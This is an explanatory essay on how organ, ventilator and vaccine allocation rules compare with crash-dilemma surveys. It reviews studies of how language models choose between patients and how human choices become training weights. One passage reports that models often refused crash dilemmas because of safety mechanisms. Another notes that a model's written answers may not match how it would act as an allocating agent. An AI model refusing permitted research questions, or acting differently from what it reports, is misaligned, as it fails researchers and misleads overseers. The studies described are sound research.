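The allocation rules for hearts have changed faster than those for livers. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) describes a change announced on 2 December 2026 that was to give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and they waited five times as long. Doctors and families had pressed for the change, but their success does not measure public opinion,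 since the people who campaign on an allocation rule are often those it affects. The liver dispute likewise can show that a technical choice moved organs from younger adults to older ones, but not which group most people in Britain would put first.

### Errors, ties and a lottery

A second problem with the liver score was that, all else equal, it predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than a patient without cancer. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The developers had used separate models and data sources for the two groups, which Narayanan and colleagues think may explain the anomaly. The fault was hard to see in either model alone, and became obvious only when researchers ran the same simulated patient through both.

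NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models' estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, except for those with cancer, although this had been a statistically significant predictor. There was also a software fault in September 2019, when an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, this altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. Answers to crash dilemmas don't show how much error people would tolerate, or who should have the power to correct it.

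The software calculates scores to five decimal places, so a difference far smaller than the error in the predictions can decide who gets the liver. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number comes first. Many of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, preferred to toss a coin when two patients' chances were nearly equal.

The scheme does use a weighted lottery elsewhere, though between groups of patients instead of individuals. Patients who need a transplant because of complications that the score handles badly wait on a separate list, ordered by time. For each liver that reaches this stage, the software picks a list at random, with a 90% chance of the scored list and a 10% chance of the separate one. These percentages reflect each group's share of new registrations. Excluding the first wave of COVID-19, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 4,910 such livers,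 491 of which went to the separate list.

### A ventilator score and a vaccine score

New York's ventilator guidelines used SOFA scores for organ failure to predict survival over a shorter period than the liver scheme did. They excluded race, but that does not ensure that the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana and colleagues (2021) compared SOFA scores with actual deaths in American hospitals and found that the scores overestimated the risk of death for Black patients relative to white patients. Under a typical crisis protocol, 9.4% of Black patients would wrongly have been left out of the highest priority group.

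Part of the problem was creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to grade kidney failure. Chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, can raise creatinine without making the current illness much more deadly. When Ashana and colleagues left creatinine out, the racial difference in accuracy shrank. Even if everyone agreed that only survival should count and that race should not, this one blood test could still lead the protocol to turn away Black patients with good odds of survival.

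In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to allocate its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine among its staff. Because of the data chosen for the formula, only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents (doctors still in specialist training) were selected, although many were treating COVID-19 patients.

Guo and Hao described the formula in *MIT Technology Review* that month. Staff earned points for age, with a bonus for those over 65 or under 25, and for how common infection had been among employees in the same job and department. Most residents were between 25 and 65, so they got no age bonus. They also rotated between departments, so they had no fixed department to enter in the formula. The formula did not directly count contact with infected patients. Stanford apologised and promised to revise the plan. The formula's designers may have valued residents as much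 as other staff, but they measured exposure with job and department records that suited people who stay in one department.

### German law on cars and on triage

Germany has written rules for both crashes and intensive care. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9 bans distinctions by personal features and forbids offsetting victims against one another, though under the rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's rules were only recommendations, but in 2021 parliament made part of Rule 9 binding by amending the Road Traffic Act. Under the amendment, a driverless car's accident-avoidance system may not weigh human lives by personal characteristics.

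Germany's triage rules began with a complaint by people with disabilities, who feared that doctors would put them last if intensive care ran short. On 16 December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature had violated the constitution by failing to protect them. The judges accepted that doctors may consider the chance of surviving the current illness. They were concerned that doctors might treat a disability as a sign of poor prospects when it did not affect that chance.

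Parliament responded in 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act to cover shortages of intensive care during a pandemic. The car column below combines the commission's rule with the 2021 amendment.

| | Driverless cars | Intensive care under the 2022 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and disability | Excluded | Excluded as criteria in themselves |
| Chance of survival | No rule | The only permitted criterion, and only in the short term |
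| Later life expectancy | No rule | Excluded |
| Shifting the harm | Must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk | No withdrawal from a patient who still needs and wants treatment |

Moral Machine participants preferred to save the young, but using that preference as a criterion would have been unlawful under either set of rules. A car can obey its rule by ignoring who the people are, whereas doctors had to examine each patient closely and then disregard part of what they learned, such as how many years the patient might live after leaving hospital. The statute also prohibited reassigning ventilators already in use, which New York's guidelines allow.

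Intensive care and emergency doctors challenged the statute, partly because of the ban on withdrawal. On 23 September 2025, the Constitutional Court declared the statute's triage rules void. It held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the power to enact them belongs to the states, not the federal parliament. The court did not decide whether short-term survival is the right criterion or whether withdrawal should be allowed.

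## How language models answer both kinds of question

The software that offers livers to patients in Britain follows a formula that outsiders can examine. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to write answers to questions, has no such formula for ventilators or kidneys. Researchers have to ask it which patient it would favour, much as they ask people, and in both cases the wording and answer options affect the answers.

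### Models in the Moral Machine

In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto published a version of the Moral Machine for language models, and a larger test followed in 2025. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, then extended it to 75 configurations, counting different settings of the same model separately. Each one judged 5,000 or 10,000 accidents that varied the website's nine features. Takemoto calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for every feature and measured how far the model's nine effects were from those of the website's visitors:

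Distance = √Σ(model's AMCE − visitors' AMCE)²

Larger models were closer to the visitors, by about 21% on average for each tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Going from one billion parameters to a thousand billion therefore roughly halves the distance. Size explained about half of the variation. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. Release date made no detectable difference after Takemoto controlled for size and reasoning, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

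A model scores better on this measure when it agrees with people's forced choices, including choices that people may not endorse as rules. For example, a model that matched visitors on eight features but gave age no weight would have a distance of 0.49, the full size of the human age effect, even though most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age.

Models can also decline to choose, which the website's visitors could not do. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to answer the crash dilemmas in initial tests because of built-in safety mechanisms. Takemoto's analysis uses only answers that pick one of the two outcomes, so refusals do not count towards the AMCE. A refusal may mean that the model treats both parties equally, or only that its training steers it away from questions about killing.

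The instructions can also change the question. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well models simulate human behaviour, includes a crash dilemma with a choice between saving a woman and two children on the crossing and saving a woman and two elderly people in the car. Its default instructions tell the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website, so a good answer predicts what visitors to the site chose. The same model might answer differently if a hospital asked for the model's own recommendation.

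### Nine models and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on questions that earlier researchers had asked people. In the questions, two patients need the only available kidney. The operation almost always succeeds, and the patient who misses out will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year.

In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, number of dependent children and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. Nine of the 14 pairs varied only one of these features, and each model answered the full set 60 times. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependent children. GPT-4o did so every time when nothing else differed, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer in 65% to 92% of its answers,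 depending on the pair.

Another experiment tested which features mattered most. It combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem and skin cancer in remission) into eight profiles, and compared every profile with every other. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but they could still prefer an older patient to a young heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Many of the models put drinking ahead of age. Some models were also much more rigid than people. Two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient regardless of other differences, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently chose the lighter drinker.

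These priorities depended partly on whether the models could see their earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could, but put age first when each pair came in a new conversation. Without the earlier answers, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was called Patient A when a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same state of health. An age weight estimated in one format would therefore not transfer even to the same kidney question in the other format.

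The models differed most from people in cases where people disagreed among themselves, and most models often chose against the human majority in those cases. They gave more weight to years of life gained and to how many hours the patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list. Crash dilemmas contain none of these features, so a model could match the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors perfectly and still rank transplant patients very differently from the public.

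People also varied far more in their answers. Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers. A hospital that asked the same model about a case 100 times might get the same answer every time, whereas some of 100 people would disagree. A model's answer to a single case is therefore much like a general rule, and people support general rules less than one-off decisions.

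Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with "Flip a coin" as a third option. People chose it throughout the set, but the nine models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with an answer such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" affected a few models, but indecision remained rare overall.

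### Training models on human choices

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models' decisions closer to people's through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. They collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people, using the first 30 per person (3,960 in all) for training and the last ten for testing. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged. The table shows how often each model predicted the person's decision.

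| Model | Two patients, before | Two patients, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree trained on the same data | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Fine-tuning helped every model, but a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, did about as well as the best fine-tuned model. The models may therefore have learned little beyond a few simple weights. The test decisions came from the same 132 people as the training examples, so the results do not show how well the models would predict other people's decisions.

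Fine-tuning shifted these models' choices towards patients who drank less or had more dependants, as in the human data. It also led them to choose the coin flip, which none had done before. However, more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A model can therefore flip the coin about as often as people do, but mostly in different cases.

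Putting a few examples in the prompt helped much less. The researchers showed larger models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 77%, so the examples contained enough information to predict a person's choices fairly well.

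### Responsible patients and random allocation

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models about both blame and allocation. They tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. Several of the models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out in April 2026. The questions compare Patient A, who has no history of harmful behaviour, with Patient B, who drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or, in some versions, ate badly. The paper takes its human answers from a 2024 study by Lok Chan and others.

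| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the behaviour (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Patient B is responsible for the organ failure (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Patient B is responsible for missing the transplant (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Deciding by the behaviour would be unfair (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Missing the kidney is Patient B's own fault (1–7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Would allocate the kidney randomly | 29% | 83% |

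About 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. Model configurations without reasoning did so in 24.7% of their answers, and those with reasoning in 9.4%. But Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A and never randomised, and GPT-5.4 mini chose Patient B, whom hardly any people chose, about 20% of the time.

The close match on responsibility comes from different scenarios than the allocation choices. The ratings from 1 to 5 concern patients who either stopped or continued the behaviour after diagnosis. In the scenarios with an allocation choice, Patient B had always stopped, and the researchers varied whether the patient could have known about the risk. This affected models' ratings far more than people's. On a scale from 1 to 7, models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 6.38 if the patient knew the risk and 3.87 if the patient had no easy access to the information.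 People's average was about 5.95 in both cases.

The gap between the models' judgments and their allocations is clearest when Patient B knew the relevant information. In that case, the models held Patient B at least as responsible for the behaviour as people did, but gave the kidney to Patient A in only 24.2% of answers. When Patient B had no access to the information, they gave it to Patient A in 7.5% of answers.

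Reasoning widened this gap, though mostly in two models. Seven models ran both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, they rated Patient B as more responsible for missing the transplant, by 0.56 points on the five-point scale, and randomised in 88.0% of answers instead of 81.5%. Much of the change came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose Patient A in 1.7% of answers with reasoning and 32.8% without. GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five gave Patient A the kidney in 5% of answers or fewer in either mode, so their rates could not fall much.

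To find out why models randomised, Hosseini and colleagues examined written reasoning from five configurations. Of 279 answers that rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose the lottery, 97% acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. These figures come from a keyword search, and the GPT models' texts were explanations written for the reader, not their internal reasoning. The texts show that the models registered the patient's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the choice.

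A model's answer can differ from the public's without being wrong. New York's triage officer also ignores blame and draws lots between adults with similar odds of survival, although the officer is allocating ventilators. On this question, most of the models were closer to a written triage rule than to the people they were compared with.

### Few coin flips in one study, mostly lotteries in the other

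The two kidney studies share three researchers and seem to contradict each other. Their set-ups differ in several ways at once.

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Twelve, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Differences between patients | Age, dependants and drinking, alone or combined | Past drinking, drug use or smoking |
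| Prognosis | Not stated for each patient | Stated to be the same for both |
| Third option | "Flip a coin", listed between the patients | "Decide Randomly", listed last |
| Other questions | None | Fairness, responsibility and fault |
| Usual answer | A patient | The lottery |

Hosseini and colleagues think the conflict comes from how the patients differed. Age, dependants and health are widely accepted reasons for preferring one patient over another, so models used them. When patients differed only in past behaviour, models did not treat that as a reason to prefer anyone and left the decision to chance.

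This cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the 14 pairs in the earlier study differed only in drinking. When forced to choose in those pairs, models usually picked the lighter drinker, and adding the coin seldom changed their answers. But they could have had a medical reason, since the questions allowed them to assume that the heavier drinker would do worse after the transplant. Hosseini and colleagues ruled this out by stating that Patient B had stopped drinking, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospect of recovery and life expectancy as Patient A. Equal prognosis may therefore matter more than the absence of other differences.

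Their hip replacement scenario gives this idea a little support. Smoking makes wounds heal badly after hip surgery, and models chose the non-smoker in 23% of answers to that scenario, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. But a few models produced most of the increase, and it was not statistically significant.

The wording of the third option probably explains little of the difference between the studies' results. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" for five models, the share choosing it fell only from 79.3% to 73.5%. The share was 59.1% with "decline to choose". They did not test the option's position, which also differed between the studies.

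Earlier questions had a larger effect. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, random allocation fell from 83% to 64%. In the older study, removing the conversation history made three models choose randomly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro then always flipped the coin in two pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one. This is likely because models repeat themselves. A conversation that begins with choices between patients leads to more such choices, and one full of questions about fairness and lotteries leads to more lotteries.

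The models may also have changed. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both studies, and it was the most sensitive to the label of the five models in the wording test. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving old and new models the same pair of patients, who differ only in past drinking, with and without the sentence that equalises their prognosis.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several models told to be fair tended to improve collective welfare instead of distributing benefits equally. This is compatible with the lotteries, because a random draw between two patients with the same prospects loses no expected years of life.

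### Inaction, context and identified victims

Models' answers also depend on which outcome happens by default. Omission bias is a tendency to prefer inaction even when rewording a question reverses what inaction leads to. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. One version asks whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer, and the other asks whether the driver will stop the friend, who is about to kill it. A model that consistently chooses the deer's death should answer yes and then no. A model that answers no both times has chosen inaction regardless of the outcome.

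The eight models, mostly small or old, answered no to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. Within each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. For example, the rate was 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for the 70B version. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it was inconsistent in the other direction, answering yes to both versions in 23% of pairs. Models answered no to both versions less often when told to state a moral principle before answering. They did so more often, on average, when made to give a tentative answer and then argue against it.

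These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected scenarios that were likely to reveal it. The average was 30% for the selected pairs and about 17% for a random sample of the full set. Answering "no" also always meant inaction, so a model that tends to say no would look biased towards inaction. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues in which models showed stronger omission bias than people, though it used only 13 pairs.

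In a hospital, this bias could leave a ventilator with whichever patient already had it. A model might answer no when a doctor asks whether to move the machine to a patient with better odds, and also answer no when asked whether to cancel a move already under way. Crash dilemmas vary whether the car swerves or stays on course, and Takemoto has published each model's AMCE for that feature. Researchers could therefore check whether models that favour staying on course also favour inaction in medical cases.

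Models and people who agree on one version of a case can also disagree on a more detailed version. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that emphasising a patient's agony changed people's judgments about assisted death but not most models', probably because of safety training. When the wrong was minor, such as acquiring an unapproved medicine, models and people generally reacted alike to added consequences.

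Raiyan (2026) reports in *Narrative over Numbers* that language models show the identifiable victim effect, and that alignment training and reasoning amplify it. Raiyan calls the effect one of the most robust findings in moral psychology, but a recent replication with people found no effect. A model that gives much more to a named child than to a group may therefore be closer to the published findings than to how the public would choose.

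### The same models in both settings

Takemoto tested models only on crash dilemmas, while the two kidney studies tested them only on decisions about patients. Some models, such as DeepSeek V3, were tested by both Takemoto and the older kidney study, but the features, prompts and answer options differ too much to compare the results directly.

The four-way experiment that would separate the effects of setting and format in people would also work for models. Researchers would have to ask each question in its own conversation, swap the order of the parties to catch models that always pick Patient A, and record refusals as a separate answer.

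If models showed the equivalent of person-level transfer, those that favour the young most in crashes would also favour them most in hospitals. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between models' age effects in the two settings with 80% power takes about 85 independent models. Takemoto's 75 configurations are too few, and many are versions of the same few models. Asking each model more times would make its score more precise but would not add independent models.

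### Answers and actions

All of these tests record what a model writes about hypothetical patients. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* calls fine-tuned models "agents", but its test on crash dilemmas also consists of questions. One asks for the moral course of action, and another asks how the model expects self-driving cars to be programmed. A model could reasonably answer them differently.

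Hosseini and colleagues cite research in which models' stated values differ from their choices in scenarios. They consider their own result different, because the models described ranking patients by behaviour as unfair and then declined to do it. The models' answers were therefore consistent, but they do not show what a model would do if it ran a waiting list and could search patient records and assign organs.

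A model that answers "Decide Randomly" has only recommended a lottery, and carrying one out is harder. Dickerson and colleagues cite studies in which models randomised badly in games such as rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that picked a patient itself, without a random number generator, might keep favouring the name at the top of the list.

Researchers could test this in a simulated transplant service with 1,000 pairs of patients who differ only in whether they once smoked. A fair lottery would give the patients who never smoked between 469 and 531 of the 1,000 kidneys about 95% of the time. If an agent recommended random allocation in a questionnaire but then gave those patients 700 kidneys, its written answers would be a poor guide to how it allocates organs.

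## From crash answers to training data for AI values

Researchers were fitting simple formulas to human moral choices before anyone fine-tuned language models on people's kidney choices. Some of the first formulas used answers from the Moral Machine. A value-learning dataset is a collection of human judgments that developers use to train or test a system's model of what people value. What the system learns depends on the questions people answered and the steps that turn their answers into numbers.

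### From choices to weights

Developers start by describing each option as a list of features. For a party in a crash dilemma, the list might give the number of people, the number of children and whether the party is crossing legally. Each feature has a weight, and an option's utility is the weighted sum of its features:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In an invented example, each person adds 1 point, being a child adds another 0.6 and crossing legally adds 0.4. One child crossing on green then scores 2.0, and one adult crossing on red scores 1.0. A logistic choice rule turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

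P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

A 1-point difference in scores means a 73% chance that a respondent spares the child, and equal scores mean a 50% chance. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

The randomness in this rule covers both disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person, and a single weight cannot distinguish them. If 75% of answers favour the young, each person may favour the young three times out of four, or three-quarters of people may always favour them and the rest never. The fitted weight is ln 3, or about 1.10, in both cases.

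### Two systems built on Moral Machine answers

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to build a system that could decide for a car. They described each party with 23 numbers, mostly counts of the website's characters, and fitted a separate set of weights for every visitor. (Their choice rule used the normal curve, which gives results very similar to the logistic one.) They then averaged everyone's weights in advance, because a car about to crash would not have time to evaluate a million separate models. The car would spare the party with the highest average score, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine the choice.

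Noothigattu and colleagues proved that many common voting rules would select the option with the highest score when a single averaged model represents the voters. Designers therefore don't need to pick a voting rule, but the averaging can change the winner. Suppose two visitors favour one party by 1 point each and a third favours the other party by 3 points. The average favours the third visitor's party by a third of a point, although that party would lose a vote two to one.

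Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two parties, and in 95.1% of choices among ten. This test compares one set of models with another, so it cannot show whether the visitors would have accepted the decisions.

Each individual model also had very little data, with 23 features fitted to about 14 choices by one visitor. Very different sets of weights can fit so few answers equally well. In simulations with 20 features, Noothigattu and colleagues found the right winner 75% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 88% of the time with 100. They expected much of the error to cancel out across many voters.

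Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with the shortage by letting people's answers inform each other's models. Their model is hierarchical, which means that it treats each person's weights as a draw from a bell curve around the average of a group, such as a country:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ_group)

Σ describes how much the weights vary among members of the group and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly usually value pregnant women highly too, a visitor's choices about infants help predict how they would choose in dilemmas about pregnant women, even if they have never faced one.

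Kim and colleagues trained the model on each visitor's first eight choices and tested it on the other five. Its predictions improved as they added people, up to 128, whereas those of models that treated every visitor separately did not. The model also identified difficult cases, as American visitors took longer to answer when it gave both outcomes similar probabilities.

Borrowing from the group makes small datasets more useful, but it can't recover preferences that nobody was able to express. Even if half the visitors would have preferred a lottery, the group average wouldn't show it. Both teams also tested their systems on the same kind of crash dilemma they had used for training, so good results there are weak evidence of how well the systems would allocate ventilators.

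### What a model learns from a forced choice

Bigman and Gray's question about men and women shows what can go wrong. Of the people who had to choose, 87.7% saved women and 12.3% saved men. If sex is the only feature, with women coded as 1 and men as 0, the fitted weight is:

w = ln(0.877 / 0.123) ≈ 1.96

Suppose a developer uses this weight in software that handles 1,000 cases in which a man and a woman are tied on everything else. The result depends on how the software uses the score.

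| Procedure | Times the woman is chosen |
|---|---|
| Always take the higher score | 1,000 |
| Choose at random, at the rate people chose | 877 |
| Hold a fair lottery | About 500 |

In a parallel group that could ask for equal treatment, 97.9% did so. Only the lottery comes close to what they wanted. If the software followed the usual practice of taking the higher score, it would favour women every time, whatever the size of the weight. Even a weight of 0.01, which corresponds to 50.25% of people choosing women, would give women all 1,000 places.

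The size of the weight does matter when the cases are not otherwise tied. If each percentage point of survival chance adds 0.05 to a patient's score (another invented figure), a weight of 1.96 makes being a woman count as much as about 39 extra percentage points. Bigman and Gray's respondents never made that comparison, because they answered about sex alone. The weight measures how lopsided their answers were, but the formula uses it as a measure of how much sex matters.

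The Moral Machine team disputed the wording of the equal-treatment answer, but after Bigman and Gray reworded it, a large majority still chose equal treatment of men and women. Collecting more forced choices would not resolve the dispute, because even ten million of them would only make the 1.96 estimate more precise.

### Weights for a kidney exchange

Some researchers have collected their training data directly in the allocation setting. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) worked on kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. Software looks for the set of swaps among these pairs that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets often tie, and Freedman and colleagues used public preferences to choose among them.

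In the first step, 100 people said which attributes a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 people in favour of considering it and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Most people did not consider race an acceptable attribute. This step screens out attributes before anyone has to choose between patients, whereas the Moral Machine did not screen out sex or social status.

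The 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. Their answers later served as a comparison for language models. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile a score p and sets the chance of choosing profile i over profile j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). This is the logistic rule again, with ln p as the utility. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236.

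These scores do not mean that the first patient's life is worth four times as much as the second's. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly warn that when people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, this does not mean society values the young patient nine times as highly. Freedman and colleagues never asked anyone to choose between two patients of one type and three of another, so they did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants.

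Using the scores to break ties still had a large effect. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients got a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

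Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. As in the example of men and women, the results depended on the ranking, not on how strong or widely shared each preference was. The researchers presented the work as a demonstration and did not recommend their weights for a real exchange.

### What a coin flip means

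Those 289 people could not choose a lottery. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients, and let one group choose a coin flip instead of a patient. The table counts all the answers. The "majority's patient" is the more popular patient in each pair.

| | Majority's patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
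| Must choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |
| Coin available (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

A developer has to decide how to count the 275 coin flips. Splitting them evenly gives the majority's patient 77% of the answers, and discarding them gives 89%. In the group that had to choose, the figure was 83%. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who flipped a coin would have picked the majority's patient if forced to choose, and their answers would have looked like a clear preference.

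Discarding the coin-flip answers would be worse than never offering the option. The log-odds in favour of the majority's patient would be 2.06, compared with 1.62 in the forced group, because only people with a firm view would remain. An option to abstain therefore improves a dataset only if the developer keeps the abstentions and models them.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to answers from a larger survey to find out why people flip coins. In one, people flip a coin when the patients' scores are nearly equal, and in another, they flip when both patients have a strong claim. No model was best for everyone. People may also flip a coin to avoid responsibility for a hard decision, and a dataset that records only "coin" doesn't separate this reason from the belief that two patients have equal claims.

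McElfresh and colleagues give an example much like the choice between men and women. When two patients differ only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people forced to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. The same problem can therefore occur in data about real allocation questions, such as who should get a kidney.

### People who change their answers

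People take most surveys for value-learning datasets only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated some pairs with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, which had 52 people in its analysis, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time for uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs.

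People were less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, so inconsistency affects both kinds of data.

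Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers made more errors (16 percentage points more for one type of model), and their predictions mostly got worse as time passed after training.

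This instability isn't visible in a fitted weight. A person who always prefers one patient but answers wrongly 14% of the time gets a weight of about 1.8, the same as someone who is sincerely torn and chooses that patient 86% of the time. If the errors are random, they mostly weaken the weights without reversing the average preference, which supports Noothigattu and colleagues' hope that noise cancels out. Errors that everyone shares would not cancel out. For example, people may choose women over men in every session and still want equal treatment.

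Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. Many of the more stable participants relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues think these participants may have been working out what they believed, or may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer should train on the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices alone don't show which happened. The researchers therefore want surveys to collect people's reasons as well.

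### Letting the people involved decide

The WeBuildAI project built an allocation rule from the judgments of people who knew the problem firsthand. It worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches food donations with hundreds of recipients such as food pantries. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients, and the rule treated models of their preferences as votes. Many of them made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

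Moral Machine visitors chose between strangers in accidents they would probably never face. WeBuildAI's participants knew how the donations worked and would be affected by the results, so they had better reasons to answer carefully. But the stakes were lower than in a hospital, and the next donation can make up for one sent to the wrong pantry.

Involvement also gives people a motive to skew the rule in their favor. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, a 2026 position paper, warns that stakeholders' conflicting aims can distort the preferences they report. A hospital with many older patients might, for example, understate how much age should count. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds that nobody should gain by lying or voting more than once. Repeat voting is easier to prevent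 in a project with a few dozen known participants than on an open website, but such a project represents far fewer people.

### Remedies and what they cost

Survey designers could add an option to treat people equally, but they would need separate buttons for "ignore this feature", "draw lots" and "I can't decide". These lead to different actions, and people who want the first often dislike the second. Adding the buttons would leave fewer answers for estimating each feature's weight. When McElfresh and colleagues gave one group the option to flip a coin, about 30% of that group's answers were coin flips. Training models to use such options is also difficult, since the language models that learned to flip coins mostly did so in different cases from people.

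Asking the same question in several formats would reveal which preferences depend on the format. A preference for saving more lives appears in nearly every format, while a preference for saving women largely disappears outside forced choice. Developers could give a feature no weight unless a preference about it appears in at least two formats. But they would need larger samples, and when formats produce different results for age, somebody still has to decide which result to use.

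Questions about rules address a different gap, which arises because people support one-off decisions more than general rules that require them, while software applies a rule. A survey could show respondents the consequence of their choice ("the younger patient would come first in every similar case") and ask whether they accept it. Freedman and colleagues' question about acceptable attributes is a simpler version. Neither question is enough by itself, because people may reject a rule in the abstract without noticing what would have to replace it.

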